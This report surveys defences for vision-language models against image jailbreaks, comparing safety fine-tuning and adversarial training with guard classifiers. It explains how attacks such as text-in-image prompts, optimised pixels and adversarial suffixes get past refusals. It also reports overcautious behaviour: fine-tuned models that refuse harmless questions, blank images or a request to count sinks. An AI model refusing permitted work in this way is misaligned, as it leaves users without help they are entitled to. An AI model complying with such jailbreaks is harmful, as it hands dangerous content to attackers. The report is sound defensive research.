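# Making vision-language models safe: training robustness into the model or adding safeguards around it

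## How images get past a model's refusals, and where a defence can sit

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, pull figures from scanned documents and operate software from screenshots. Developers train most of them to refuse certain requests, such as for instructions on building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer that the developer meant the model to refuse.

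Attackers can also use images to jailbreak a model, because a model that refuses a request in words may comply when part of the request is a picture. Developers can train the model to resist these attacks, which stores the protection in its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and add components around the model, such as a filter that checks each request. How well either approach works depends partly on how an image affects the model's internal processing.

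### From picture to answer

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a dog on grass and asks which animal it shows. Most VLMs use three components to answer. A vision encoder divides the photograph into small patches and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A projector, usually a small network, converts each embedding into the format the language model uses for text. The language model, the kind of text generator used in ordinary chatbots, receives the converted patches and the question as one sequence and produces the answer.

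Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put the whole arrangement in one formula, which in simplified notation is:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer. E is the encoder, P the projector and f the language model. The function emb turns the question's tokens (words and pieces of words) into embeddings, and the semicolon joins the two sequences. The language model processes the projected patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings".

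Lee and colleagues attached a 50-million-parameter projector to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and traced a photograph of a dog on grass through the model's 78 layers. A simple classifier could already separate object from background in the projector's output, and by layer 12 the patches covering the dog corresponded to the word "dog". Yet the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.02 at the input and reached 0.91 only by layer 77. So a concept can reach the language model more or less intact in a form quite unlike its training text.

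Their model is unusual because its encoder and language model stayed frozen, whereas most developers now train the parts together. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind Qwen3-VL, first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts on roughly 2.1 trillion more. Qwen3-VL is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and change it. Many defence experiments use an older open-weight model, LLaVA-1.5, which *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes as a direct bridge between a vision encoder and a language model. Results on LLaVA-1.5 may not carry over to models whose parts have had far more training together.

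### Why refusals weaken

A language model learns to refuse late in training, from examples of harmful requests that are mostly text. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that unsafe combinations of image and text are much harder to collect, so VLMs typically inherit their refusals from the language model and get little safety training of their own.

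The same researchers examined what happens to the inherited refusals. They recorded a model's internal states on text requests it refused and on those it accepted. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of internal states, and moving a state along it makes refusal more likely. They then ran safe and unsafe images through three open-weight models (Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B) and measured how closely each state lined up with that direction. Safe and unsafe images scored nearly the same. When the researchers subtracted the average state that randomly coloured images produce, the two groups moved apart in all three models. This suggests that the signal learned from text carries over to images, but that something common to all images obscures it.

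In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between image and text embeddings in a handful of older models, including LLaVA-1.5, and compared it with how often each model gave unsafe answers to 750 harmful prompts. Models with a wider gap tended to give more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71, though so few models are weak evidence for a correlation. Their training experiment is better evidence. When they penalised the gap while training the projector, unsafe answers fell by up to 16.3%, even though they had added no safety examples.

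### Three kinds of image attack

In the simplest attack, the attacker puts the harmful request in the image as text and types an innocent-looking instruction beside it. VLMs read text in images well, but they refuse mainly when harmful requests are typed. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, ran a well-known attack of this kind, FigStep, against ten models and recorded the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful answer. The ASR was 4.2% on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 15.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 51.3% on the open-weight GLM-4.1V. The other four open-weight models fell between 28% and 45%.

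Jia and colleagues suggest that open-weight models do worse because they lack strong text-recognition filters and guard modules. That may be right, but their results are not enough to confirm it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are hosted models, which users can reach only through a service the provider controls. The provider can run filters around the model, so an outsider who gets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the weights or from a filter.

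In the second kind of attack, the image illustrates the harmful request without necessarily stating it. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), an early benchmark, paired each malicious question with a relevant image from a web search and with a randomly chosen irrelevant one. LLaVA-1.5 refused or added a warning when the image was irrelevant, but complied far more often when it was relevant. The paper's hypothesis is that a relevant image makes the model rely on its image-and-text training, which usually included no safety examples, whereas with an irrelevant image the language model's refusal behaviour still determines the response. This does not fit easily with the claim by Yang and colleagues, who cite earlier experiments, that even a blank or irrelevant image can undo a refusal. The difference may be due to the models and prompts used in each experiment.

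In the third kind of attack, an algorithm adjusts an image's pixels, usually within a set limit, to make the harmful answer as probable as possible. *Retention Score* (2024) describes such changes as "subtle to the human eye" and recounts an experiment in which a single optimised image made a safety-trained VLM follow many sorts of harmful instructions. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the adjustment directly. To attack a hosted model, the attacker has to optimise the image on another model and hope the effect transfers. Jia and colleagues tried five optimisation methods on MiniGPT-4, an older open-weight model, and ASR ranged from 15.4% to 62.9%. The method with the highest ASR optimised the text as well as the image.

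Other attacks mix these kinds or fall outside them. Some split the harmful intent between picture and text so that each looks harmless alone, and a filter that checks the two separately would probably miss them. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated 17 recent VLMs, still describes combined inputs as an easy way past safeguards built for a single kind of input.

### Where a defence can sit

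A harmful request travels the same path as the photograph of the dog, and a developer can step in at several points along it.

A guard classifier (a separate model that labels a request or an answer as harmful or harmless) can block a request before it reaches the model. Input preprocessing changes or tests the request. One method removes noise from the image to counter optimised pixels. Another replaces the image with a caption, so the language model receives the request as text, the form in which its refusals work best. The developer can also add a safety prompt, a standing instruction to watch for harmful content.

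A developer can build a defence into the weights of any of the model's three parts (the vision encoder, the projector and the language model). Safety fine-tuning continues training on examples in which harmful requests are refused and harmless ones are answered. Adversarial training uses inputs that an algorithm optimises during training to make the current model fail. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that harden the vision encoder alone, methods that retrain the language model, and one method, ProEAT, that applies adversarial training to the projector and the language model together.

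A defence can work on the model's internal states while the model computes its answer. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads those states, can flag a request as harmful. D'Incà and colleagues alter the states instead. Their method corrects a state for the component common to all images, then checks whether the result points towards refusal. If it does, the method pushes the state further in that direction as the model generates its first token; otherwise it does nothing. Neither technique changes the model's weights, but both need access to its internal states, which customers of a hosted service do not have.

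A guard classifier can inspect the model's answer before the user sees it. The form of the attack matters less here because the classifier looks for harmful text in the answer, whether the request came as text in an image, a photograph or altered pixels. Some systems block a harmful answer, and others pass it to a second model that rewrites it.

Researchers classify these defences differently. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a defence as internal if it modifies the model or the query, which includes safety prompts, captions and added noise. It counts only filters before the model and repairs after it as external. Jia and colleagues instead class safety prompts and captioning as "off-model" defences. From here on, this report follows *EVA* (2026) in sorting defences by whether they alter the target model's parameters. Trained-in robustness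 is resistance stored in the weights, and an external safeguard is any component that runs around the model without changing its weights.

| Defence | Long and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | By the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | internal | on-model | trained-in |
| Added safety prompt | internal | off-model | external |
| Caption in place of the image | internal | off-model | external |
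| Steering the output during generation | internal | on-model | external, with access to the model's interior |
| Guard classifier | external | off-model | external |

The results that Long and colleagues label "internal" include some from safety prompts, so counting them all as evidence for training would credit training with the effects of those prompts.

### What the scores measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempts that succeed, but laboratories define success differently. Jia and colleagues count an attempt only if the answer scores at least 3 on each of three scales, which measure harmfulness, fit to the request and level of detail. Yang and colleagues use a separate judge model to label each answer as harmful or harmless. D'Incà and colleagues mostly track the refusal rate instead, by matching answers against stock phrases such as "I am sorry". A vague answer that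 doesn't refuse could count as a success for the attacker under one rule and a failure under another, so a comparison of two defences is most meaningful when one laboratory has tested both with the same judge.

A defence can also minimise ASR by refusing everything, so a second measure is needed for over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. When D'Incà and colleagues strengthened the refusal signal at layer 10 of Gemma 3 without correcting for the common image component, the model refused 96.4% of safe inputs. A model may over-refuse even when it has processed the image. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) studies safety-trained VLMs that decline to answer although they may hold the relevant visual information internally.

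### Train, guard, or both

The best reason for training is that the protection is in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it by default. A developer who publishes a model cannot make those people run a filter. *SoK* (2026), a survey of defences for text models, calls fine-tuning attractive in the long term because it puts safety into the parameters and adds almost no overhead to each request. For images specifically, Yang and colleagues argue that if the weakness arises when the developer joins the encoder to the language model, it should be repaired at that step. The usual objections are that training is expensive and can produce what *SafeThinker* (2026) calls shallow alignment, in which an attacker who controls the opening words of an answer gets the rest of it too.

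Advocates of external defences stress that a provider can replace or update a guard without retraining the model it protects, which helps when new attacks appear faster than new models. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) attributes industry's wide adoption of external defences to this modularity, and Jia and colleagues note that the same guard can serve many different VLMs. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also favours external defences for being lightweight and needing no retraining, but cautions that they may weaken when an attacker escalates gradually over a long prompt or several steps. Running a guard as an additional model also adds delay and memory use, which *Snare* (2026) names as a key limitation. Much of the argument on both sides comes from work on text-only models, and the trade-offs could differ when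 models also take images.

Some researchers combine training with added safeguards. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) maps six stages, from training to a guard on the output, and studies combinations of defences across them, since an attack that gets past one stage may fail at another. Yang and colleagues emphasise training, but report that their method improved some existing defences by up to 18.2% when the two were used together. Li and colleagues argue that stacking separate defences for each kind of input does not scale, wastes effort on inputs that nobody has tampered with, and can damage the links between image and text that the model relies on. They prefer a single framework that covers the stages where image and text interact inside the model. Their objection applies most to separate image and text filters, and much less to a safety-trained model with one guard that checks the whole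 exchange.

The disagreement is over which approach stops more attacks, what each costs, and whether each still works after the model is released. The approach that stops more attacks at first may not do so once attackers know the defence and design attacks against it. Another layer helps little if the same attack defeats every layer.

Developers pay a large upfront expense to train robustness into a model, and pay it again for each new model, while a guard adds computation and delay to every request. Either defence can also block requests from harmless users, which attack success rate (ASR) does not measure.

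Whether a defence survives users' changes to the model matters only for open-weight models, but for those it may outweigh the other considerations. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the guard without any technical skill. Trained-in refusals are harder to remove, but the same person can train the model further, so the case for putting safety in the weights depends heavily on how much of it survives that training.

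## Laboratory tests of safety fine-tuning and adversarial training

Safety fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is enough to stop the simpler image attacks. Images that an attacker optimises using the model's weights are much harder to stop, and in the tests below only adversarial training brought their success rate close to zero.

### VLGuard

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) attributed the weakened refusals of open-weight VLMs to visual training, which included some harmful data and made the language model forget part of what it had learned about refusing. D'Incà and colleagues, working with newer models, found instead that the refusal signal is still there but hidden behind a component common to all images. Both may happen, perhaps in different models. A forgotten refusal needs new training, whereas a hidden one may need only a correction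 to the model's internal states.

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a dataset for safety fine-tuning. It contains about 2,000 harmful requests, each with a refusal, and about 1,000 harmless ones with ordinary answers. The harm can be in the picture or in the question. Many of the harmless pictures appear twice, once with a harmless question and once with a harmful one, so the picture alone doesn't determine whether the model should refuse.

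The harmless examples are necessary because a model fine-tuned only on refusals can get a perfect training score by refusing everything. For the same reason, Zong and colleagues mixed in 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data. A developer can add VLGuard to the visual training or apply it afterwards to a finished model. Outsiders who lack the original training data, as is usual with recent open-weight models, can only apply it afterwards.

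Zong and colleagues reported that safety fine-tuning brought the success rates of several attacks that need no access to the weights close to zero in many cases, with little loss of helpfulness. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, tested the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 models that Zong's team had released and got similar results. The success rate of FigStep, which writes the harmful request into the image, fell from 40% to 2% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 46% to 0% on the 13-billion-parameter model.

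The same models did badly against ImgJP, an attack that uses the target model's weights to optimise an image. The attack success rate fell only from 59% to 36% on the 13B model, and rose from 75% to 88% on the 7B model. The attack trains one image on 25 questions and then tests it on 100 others, so the rise may partly reflect an image that happened to work unusually well. VLGuard still gave little protection against ImgJP, and Zong and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about attackers who have the weights.

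### What sets off the refusals

A low ASR on FigStep doesn't show what the model has learned to refuse. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, examined this in two newer models, Qwen2-VL 7B and InternVL2.5 8B. VLGuard reduced the ASR on FigStep to zero for both. They then used MSSBench, which pairs the same innocent question with two innocent pictures, one of which makes the request dangerous. For example, advice on practising a golf swing is safe for someone at a driving range but dangerous for someone in a crowded room. A good model helps in the safe case and warns the user in the unsafe one.

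Before fine-tuning, InternVL2.5 correctly handled 99.7% of the safe cases and 3% of the unsafe ones, so it helped almost regardless of the picture. After fine-tuning on VLGuard, it correctly handled 63.3% of the safe cases and 60.3% of the unsafe ones. Ding and colleagues suspected that the model had just become more likely to refuse. To check, they kept the safe questions but replaced the pictures with a blank white image. InternVL2.5 refused 48.7% of the time and Qwen2-VL 42.2%, both more often than with the original pictures.

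A white rectangle contains nothing harmful, so these models had to some extent learned to refuse whenever an image was present. Ding and colleagues attribute this to VLGuard's answers, most of which are short refusals that begin "I'm sorry". Accuracy on ordinary tasks also fell. On MMT-Bench, where questions involve several images, Qwen2-VL dropped from 62.9% to 45.8%, and most of the wrong answers that the researchers examined began with an apology. InternVL2.5 lost only two points. However, the training data in these runs had twice as many harmful examples as harmless ones and left out the 5,000 ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues had used. When Ding and colleagues added ordinary examples to a later version, over-refusal decreased, but general accuracy did not fully recover.

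They also had a larger model, InternVL2.5 78B, rewrite the reply to each harmful VLGuard example so that it first explained why the input was unsafe and then gave a safe response. With these replies as training labels, Qwen2-VL got back to 61.8% on MMT-Bench. On MSSBench, InternVL2.5 rose to 88.3% on the safe cases but fell to 35.4% on the unsafe ones.

Adding a model's MSSBench scores on safe and unsafe cases shows how well it tells the pictures apart. A model that ignored the picture and refused a fixed share of questions would total about 100, because refusing more often would raise its score on unsafe cases and lower its score on safe ones by the same amount. InternVL2.5 totaled 123.7 after training on the original VLGuard, with its short refusals, and 123.8 after training on the reasoned ones. Training on the original VLGuard had therefore already helped it tell the pictures apart a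 little, and the new answers made it refuse less often without improving that ability.

### Training on reasons: the Multi-Image Safety dataset

Ding and colleagues concluded that VLGuard's inputs were too simple as well. A model can handle most of them by recognising an unsafe object, such as a weapon, without working out what the user wants. Their Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS) therefore gives the model two pictures and an instruction that connects them. A picture of a camera and one of a bedroom are each harmless, but an instruction that connects them can be a request for help with covert surveillance.

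Other AI models produced most of the material. A language model wrote harmful requests involving two objects, then replaced the objects' names with references to pictures of them and toned down the wording. An image generator drew the objects, and human experts filtered and sorted the results with GPT-4o. Requests whose text still showed dangerous intent went into a training set of 4,000. The test set has 2,185 cases with neutral text, and the researchers made another 100 from real photographs.

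In the training answers, the model names what is in both pictures, reasons about the risk that the instruction creates and then responds safely. The researchers added 500 ordinary question-and-answer examples and fine-tuned the projector and the language model on the whole set. They call this recipe MIRage. Its effects on InternVL2.5 8B were large:

| Test | Before | After MIRage |
|---|---|---|
| MIS, unsafe objects visible (ASR) | 80.1% | 0.2% |
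| MIS, harmless objects only (ASR) | 84.5% | 0.2% |
| MIS, real photographs (ASR) | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| FigStep (ASR) | 38.8% | 0.6% |
| JailBreakV, 280 mixed jailbreaks (ASR) | 18.6% | 3.2% |
| MSSBench, unsafe cases handled correctly | 3.0% | 40.0% |
| MSSBench, safe cases handled correctly | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| Average accuracy on five general benchmarks | 60.47% | 61.30% |

After this training, three other open-weight models also gave unsafe answers to less than 2% of the cases in each of the two main parts of the MIS test. GPT-4o, which did not have this training, gave unsafe answers to 46.2% of the cases with visibly unsafe objects and 65.3% of the cases without them.

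The near-zero MIS scores are the weakest evidence here because the same process produced the test and training cases. FigStep and JailBreakV are better tests of whether the safety training generalizes. Ding and colleagues also tested this better by removing all privacy and self-harm examples from training, and the model still resisted requests of both kinds. On MSSBench the two scores add up to 127.7, only four points more than VLGuard's total. The model may write out its reasoning about what it sees, but it still misses 60% of the cases where the danger depends on the scene.

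The gain in general accuracy is 0.83 percentage points, too small to show that safety training makes a model more capable. More importantly, accuracy did not fall, whereas VLGuard with reasoned answers lowered the same model's accuracy by about two points. MIRage kept accuracy at 60.5% even without the 500 ordinary examples, but replacing its reasoned answers with ones containing "I'm sorry" lowered it to 59.9%. The form of the answer seems to protect general accuracy at least as much as the ordinary examples do.

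In Ding and colleagues' own over-refusal tests, the method made the model refuse more harmless requests, although they describe it as free of trade-offs. On MSSBench, the model lost 12 points on the safe cases. On MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests that look alarming, its refusal rate rose from 5.7% to 20.3%. That is far lower than the 87.3% after VLGuard, but users would notice the increase. General benchmarks contain few requests that look dangerous, so a model can keep its full score on them while refusing more harmless questions about medicines or kitchen knives.

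### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Neither VLGuard nor MIS contains inputs that an algorithm has optimised against the model, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuned models remain open to some adversarial attacks. Adversarial training puts such attacks into the training loop. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, give the standard formula, which comes from work on image classifiers:

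min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The loss L is high when the model's output is far from y. The attacker may add any change δ from an allowed set S, such as one that shifts each pixel by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The inner maximisation finds the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make the average (E) of this worst-case loss as low as possible.

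No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so an algorithm approximates it with a limited number of small steps. The strength of the defence therefore depends on the strength of the simulated attacks, because a model trained on weak attacks learns to resist only weak ones.

A jailbreak also differs from a classification error because the right answer, a refusal, can be worded in many ways, and the attacker may change the image, the text or both. SafeMLLM, a method by Yin and colleagues, deals with this. One step of its training works as follows.

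The algorithm draws four harmful questions. For each of them GPT-4 Turbo has written a compliant opening c, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and a refusal r. The algorithm then places eight artificial token embeddings in front of the question, where an image would normally go, and eight behind it, where an attacker might append a string of text. At first these embeddings come from ordinary words. With the model's weights frozen, the algorithm adjusts them over 40 small steps to reduce the attack loss:

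L_attack = −Σ log p(c | q) − λ Σ log σ( log p(c | q) − log p(r | q) )

Here q is the question with the artificial embeddings around it, the sums run over the four questions, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The first term makes the compliant opening more probable. The second, which has a small weight of λ = 0.1, is the contrastive term and makes that opening more probable relative to the refusal. Yin and colleagues included the contrastive term because an attack can raise the chance of compliance and still leave refusal likely enough for the model to refuse.

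Next the algorithm freezes the embeddings and updates the model. The defence loss is the same expression with c and r exchanged, so the model learns to refuse despite the attack. At the same time, the model trains on four harmless image-and-question pairs, and a separate utility loss penalises bad answers. The cycle runs 250 times, each time with new questions and fresh embeddings. This differs slightly from the textbook formula because the attack and the defence each have their own loss, but the alternation is the same.

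The attack uses no images. This relies on the assumption that embeddings in the image's position can stand in for whatever an optimised image might do to the language model. The embeddings require much less computation because they take up eight tokens, compared with 576 for an image in LLaVA-1.5. Yin and colleagues compared this method with a version that optimised real images during training. On LLaVA-1.5 13B, each cycle took 264 seconds with images and 39 with embeddings, and ImgJP had an ASR of zero against both versions.

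### SafeMLLM's results

Yin and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, updating the projector and the language model but not the vision encoder. They ran six attacks, four of which used the trained model's own weights. Averaged over the six models, ImgJP's ASR fell from 64% to 1.5%. The ASR of VAA, a second image attack, fell from 35.8% to 0.4%. GCG, which adds an optimised string of odd-looking text to the question, fell from 59% to zero. AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts, fell from 81.2% to 0.2%. The other two attacks, FigStep and the image-and-keyword attack from MM-SafetyBench, do not need the weights, and both ended with an ASR of 0.1% or below.

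Yin and colleagues applied two existing adversarial training methods, R2D2 and CAT, to the language model alone and then reconnected it to the vision parts. ImgJP still succeeded 32% of the time after R2D2 and 19.8% after CAT. FigStep's success rate fell from 35% on the untreated models to 26% after R2D2 and 18.7% after CAT. So making the language model robust gives the VLM some protection against image attacks, but a good deal of the robustness is lost.

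The contrastive term mattered for only some models. Without it, ImgJP's ASR was 23% on MiniGPT-4 13B and 18% on InstructBLIP 13B, but still zero on LLaVA-1.5 13B. Yin and colleagues think LLaVA-1.5 depended less on the term because its language model had already received more safety training.

Training did little harm to the models' overall performance on ordinary tasks. Their total scores on MM-Vet, a test of 217 questions about images, changed by between −0.7 and +3.5 points. But on reading text in images, InstructBLIP 7B's score fell from 22.6 to 13.5 and MiniGPT-4 13B's from 14.2 to 9.3, while both LLaVA models improved slightly. With so few questions, these drops could be noise, but they are worth checking because a model that reads text poorly will also look safer against FigStep.

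### Hardening the encoder, the projector or both

Earlier researchers had applied adversarial training to the vision encoder alone. The best-known result is Robust CLIP, an encoder trained to produce nearly the same embeddings for an image before and after an attacker alters its pixels. When Lu and colleagues put it into LLaVA-1.5 7B, FigStep's ASR barely moved, from 36% to 34%, and accuracy on general questions fell from 55% to 50%. The small effect on FigStep makes sense because the attack relies on plainly legible text in the image, not subtle pixel changes, and a robust encoder still passes that text on. The same approach worked much better on another model, mPLUG-Owl2, where FigStep's ASR fell from 32% to 4%.

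Lu and colleagues applied the defence one step later, at the projector. The first part of their method, ProEAT (called E²AT in a later version), alters an image to push the projector's output as far as possible from its output for the clean image. Training then reduces the squared distance between the two outputs. With this part alone, FigStep's ASR on LLaVA-1.5 fell to 4%, and the ASR of attacks with a relevant picture fell from 32% to 16%.

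The full method trains the projector and the language model together. It pairs 520 harmful questions with ordinary photographs, alters the photographs' pixels within the limit of 8/255 and uses GCG to find a text suffix, with both changes aimed at the harmful answer. The model learns to refuse these combined attacks and to keep answering examples from its normal training data. A fixed balance between the two goals may suit one phase of training and not another, so ProEAT shifts it continually:

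w_normal = M_normal / (M_normal + M_attack)

w_attack = M_attack / (M_normal + M_attack)

M_normal and M_attack are running averages of recent losses on ordinary and attacked inputs. If the model has lately done worse at refusing attacks than at answering ordinary questions, the attack examples get more weight in the next update. An extra term discourages the model from drifting from a reference model's behaviour.

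Lu and colleagues tested three open-weight models on five kinds of attack from the JailBreakV-28K collection, three textual and two visual. The average attack success rate fell from 45.2% to 5.4% on LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 26.6% to 0.2% on Bunny 4B, and from 43.4% to 6.8% on mPLUG-Owl2. The reported accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a small test of general image questions, rose from 54.5% to 57.7% on LLaVA-1.5 and fell from 65.0% to 61.5% on mPLUG-Owl2.

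Making Bunny robust probably lowered its accuracy by closer to three or four percentage points than the 0.7 that Lu and colleagues report (from 55.4% to 54.7%). A breakdown by training round links the 54.7% figure to the first round, when FigStep still succeeded 17% of the time. The near-zero ASR came in the second and third rounds, when accuracy was 52.7% and 51.3%.

The success rates for individual attacks on LLaVA-1.5 are also inconsistent. In the main results, FigStep succeeds 18% of the time and the relevant-picture attack never does. In a later comparison of what appears to be the same configuration, with the same accuracy of 57.7%, FigStep succeeds 7% of the time and the relevant-picture attack 27%. The average success rates (5.4% and 7%) are close enough to support the claim of a large overall improvement, but the individual rates vary too much to show which visual attack ProEAT handles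 better.

| | SafeMLLM | ProEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Parts it trains | projector and language model | projector and language model |
| Attack during training | 16 artificial embeddings around the question | altered pixels and a text suffix |
| Balance of safety and usefulness | fixed | shifts with recent losses |
| Models | six, from 7B to 13B | three, from 4B to 8B |
| Average ASR before | 16% to 81%, by attack | 27% to 45%, by model |
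| Average ASR after | 0% to 1.5%, by attack | 0.2% to 6.8%, by model |
| Reported change on ordinary tasks | −0.7 to +3.5 points on MM-Vet | −3.5 to +3.2 points on LLaVA-Bench |

SafeMLLM's results are better than ProEAT's, but the two teams used different attack collections and judges. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo decide whether an answer was harmful, while Lu and colleagues used models based on LLaVA. The closest thing to a common test is FigStep on LLaVA-1.5 7B, where the attack's success rate fell from 40% to zero with SafeMLLM and from 36% to either 18% or 7% with ProEAT. This favours SafeMLLM, though the test had only 50 questions. It also suggests that optimising real pixels during training, the compute-heavy part of ProEAT, may not be necessary.

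### Refusing for the wrong reason

All of these methods reward a model for refusing the harmful examples in its training set, regardless of which feature of the example triggers the refusal. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that safety fine-tuning often teaches a VLM to react to superficial wording. If certain question words appear mostly in harmful training examples, the model can learn to refuse when it sees those words and answer when it sees others. It will then do well on any test with similarly phrased questions.

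In tests, replacing one word in a harmful question with a word that the model associated with ordinary answers often got past a fine-tuned model's refusals. Words associated with refusal also made the model reject harmless questions. One learned shortcut can thus cause a model both to answer harmful questions and to refuse harmless ones, which casts some doubt on the common view that developers must accept more of one error to reduce the other.

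Their remedy is machine unlearning, which trains the model to lose harmful knowledge without pairing harmful questions with refusals. The model therefore has less opportunity to learn that a particular word calls for a refusal. Under the one-word attack, unlearning reduced ASR by up to 60.17% compared with safety fine-tuning, and it cut needless refusals by more than 84.20%. The 60.17% figure is the best case across settings, so a typical improvement would be smaller.

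The results from Ding and colleagues fit this account. When they gave InternVL2.5 the safe MSSBench questions without images, the VLGuard version still refused 38% of them, so something in the text must have contributed to the refusals. Qwen2-VL refused only 17.6% in the same test, so the strength of the shortcut probably varies with the model.

Adversarial training can produce blanket refusals too. Lu and colleagues tried training LLaVA-1.5 with one stock refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't", instead of varied refusals written by GPT-4. This lowered the attack success rate for some attacks, but the model began to give the stock reply to legitimate questions. Its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 57.7% when trained with the varied refusals. When Yin and colleagues left out the loss on harmless examples, InstructBLIP 13B's helpfulness score fell from 7.3 to 2.0 out of 10. A model trained this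 way refused to count the sinks in a bathroom, citing safety.

Both teams avoided the worst of this by using varied refusals and harmless data. Neither tested the one-word attack, so their models may still rely partly on wording too. GCG and AutoDAN change far more than one word of the text, and SafeMLLM's near-perfect record against them is some evidence that its refusals are less brittle than VLGuard's. But those attacks search for any text that works, and they can miss a simple substitution that a person would think of.

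### The attackers and models in these tests

The results depend heavily on how hard the simulated attackers tried. Yin and colleagues were generous in giving theirs the trained model's weights and no limit on how visibly they could change the image. But the attackers used standard settings, such as 100 optimisation steps for ImgJP and 500 for GCG, and did not adapt their attacks to SafeMLLM. An ASR of zero therefore means that a known attack failed at its standard settings.

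Lu and colleagues also tested ProEAT against an attacker who knows how it works. With 100 attempts per attack on LLaVA-1.5, the ASR of BAP, which optimises image and text together, fell from 68% to 2%. GCG fell from 98% to 8% and AutoDAN from 100% to 8%. These are good results, though the model had been trained on text attacks generated with GCG.

Another reason for caution is that every VLM given safety training in these experiments has between 4 and 13 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024. Several, including MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, had little safety training beforehand, so they had a lot of room to improve. A current model that already refuses most FigStep images has less room to improve and may have more general ability to lose. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better on their 13B models than on their 7B ones, and suggest that the additional trainable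 parameters helped. Large models would be easier to protect if that trend continued, but two sizes are too few to tell whether it does.

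## Laboratory tests of guard classifiers and input preprocessing

Guard classifiers do well on some tests and much worse on others. Their accuracy depends partly on whether the harm lies in the text, the picture or the combination of the two, so a single overall score can hide large differences between these cases. Input preprocessing is more specialised, because each method exploits a weakness in certain attacks and has little effect on attacks without it.

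### How a guard reaches a decision

Most guards are language models or VLMs fine-tuned to classify. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Meta built from a 7-billion-parameter text model. Its prompt contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the request or the answer, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard then writes "safe", or "unsafe" and the numbers of the categories that apply. Later guards in the Llama Guard family kept this format.

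To check a request, the guard takes the user's text and image as input. To check an answer, it takes both the request and the VLM's answer, because a reply such as "yes, about two grams" means little on its own.

Inan and colleagues describe the guard's output as binary decision scores. With a guard of this type, a developer can calculate the score from the probabilities of the two possible first words:

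s = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))

The system blocks the exchange if s reaches a threshold t. At t = 0.5, it follows whichever word is more probable. A lower threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones.

Researchers describe this trade-off with a few standard measures. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful. Many papers report only F1, which combines two of these:

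F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best threshold varies from test to test. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a text-only guard from Alibaba that can label a request "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Its strict setting treats controversial requests as harmful, while its loose setting treats them as safe. On ToxicChat, the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 63.6% in the strict setting and 82.0% in the loose one. On WildGuardTest, the strict setting scored higher, at 89.3% against 86.3%.

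### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) extended Meta's guard to images in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter VLM, on 22,500 examples for checking requests and 40,034 for checking answers. People wrote the prompts and paired them with images. Meta's models then produced harmless answers and, when jailbroken, harmful ones. Humans or a much larger language model labeled the data.

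During training, the researchers randomly removed categories that an example did not violate and shuffled the numbering of the rest. This discourages the guard from memorising a fixed policy, so a developer can later leave out a category by editing the prompt.

They compared the guard with GPT-4o on an internal test set:

| Guard and task | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
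| Llama Guard 3 Vision, requests | 89.1% | 62.3% | 73.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, requests | 54.4% | 84.3% | 66.1% | 48.5% |
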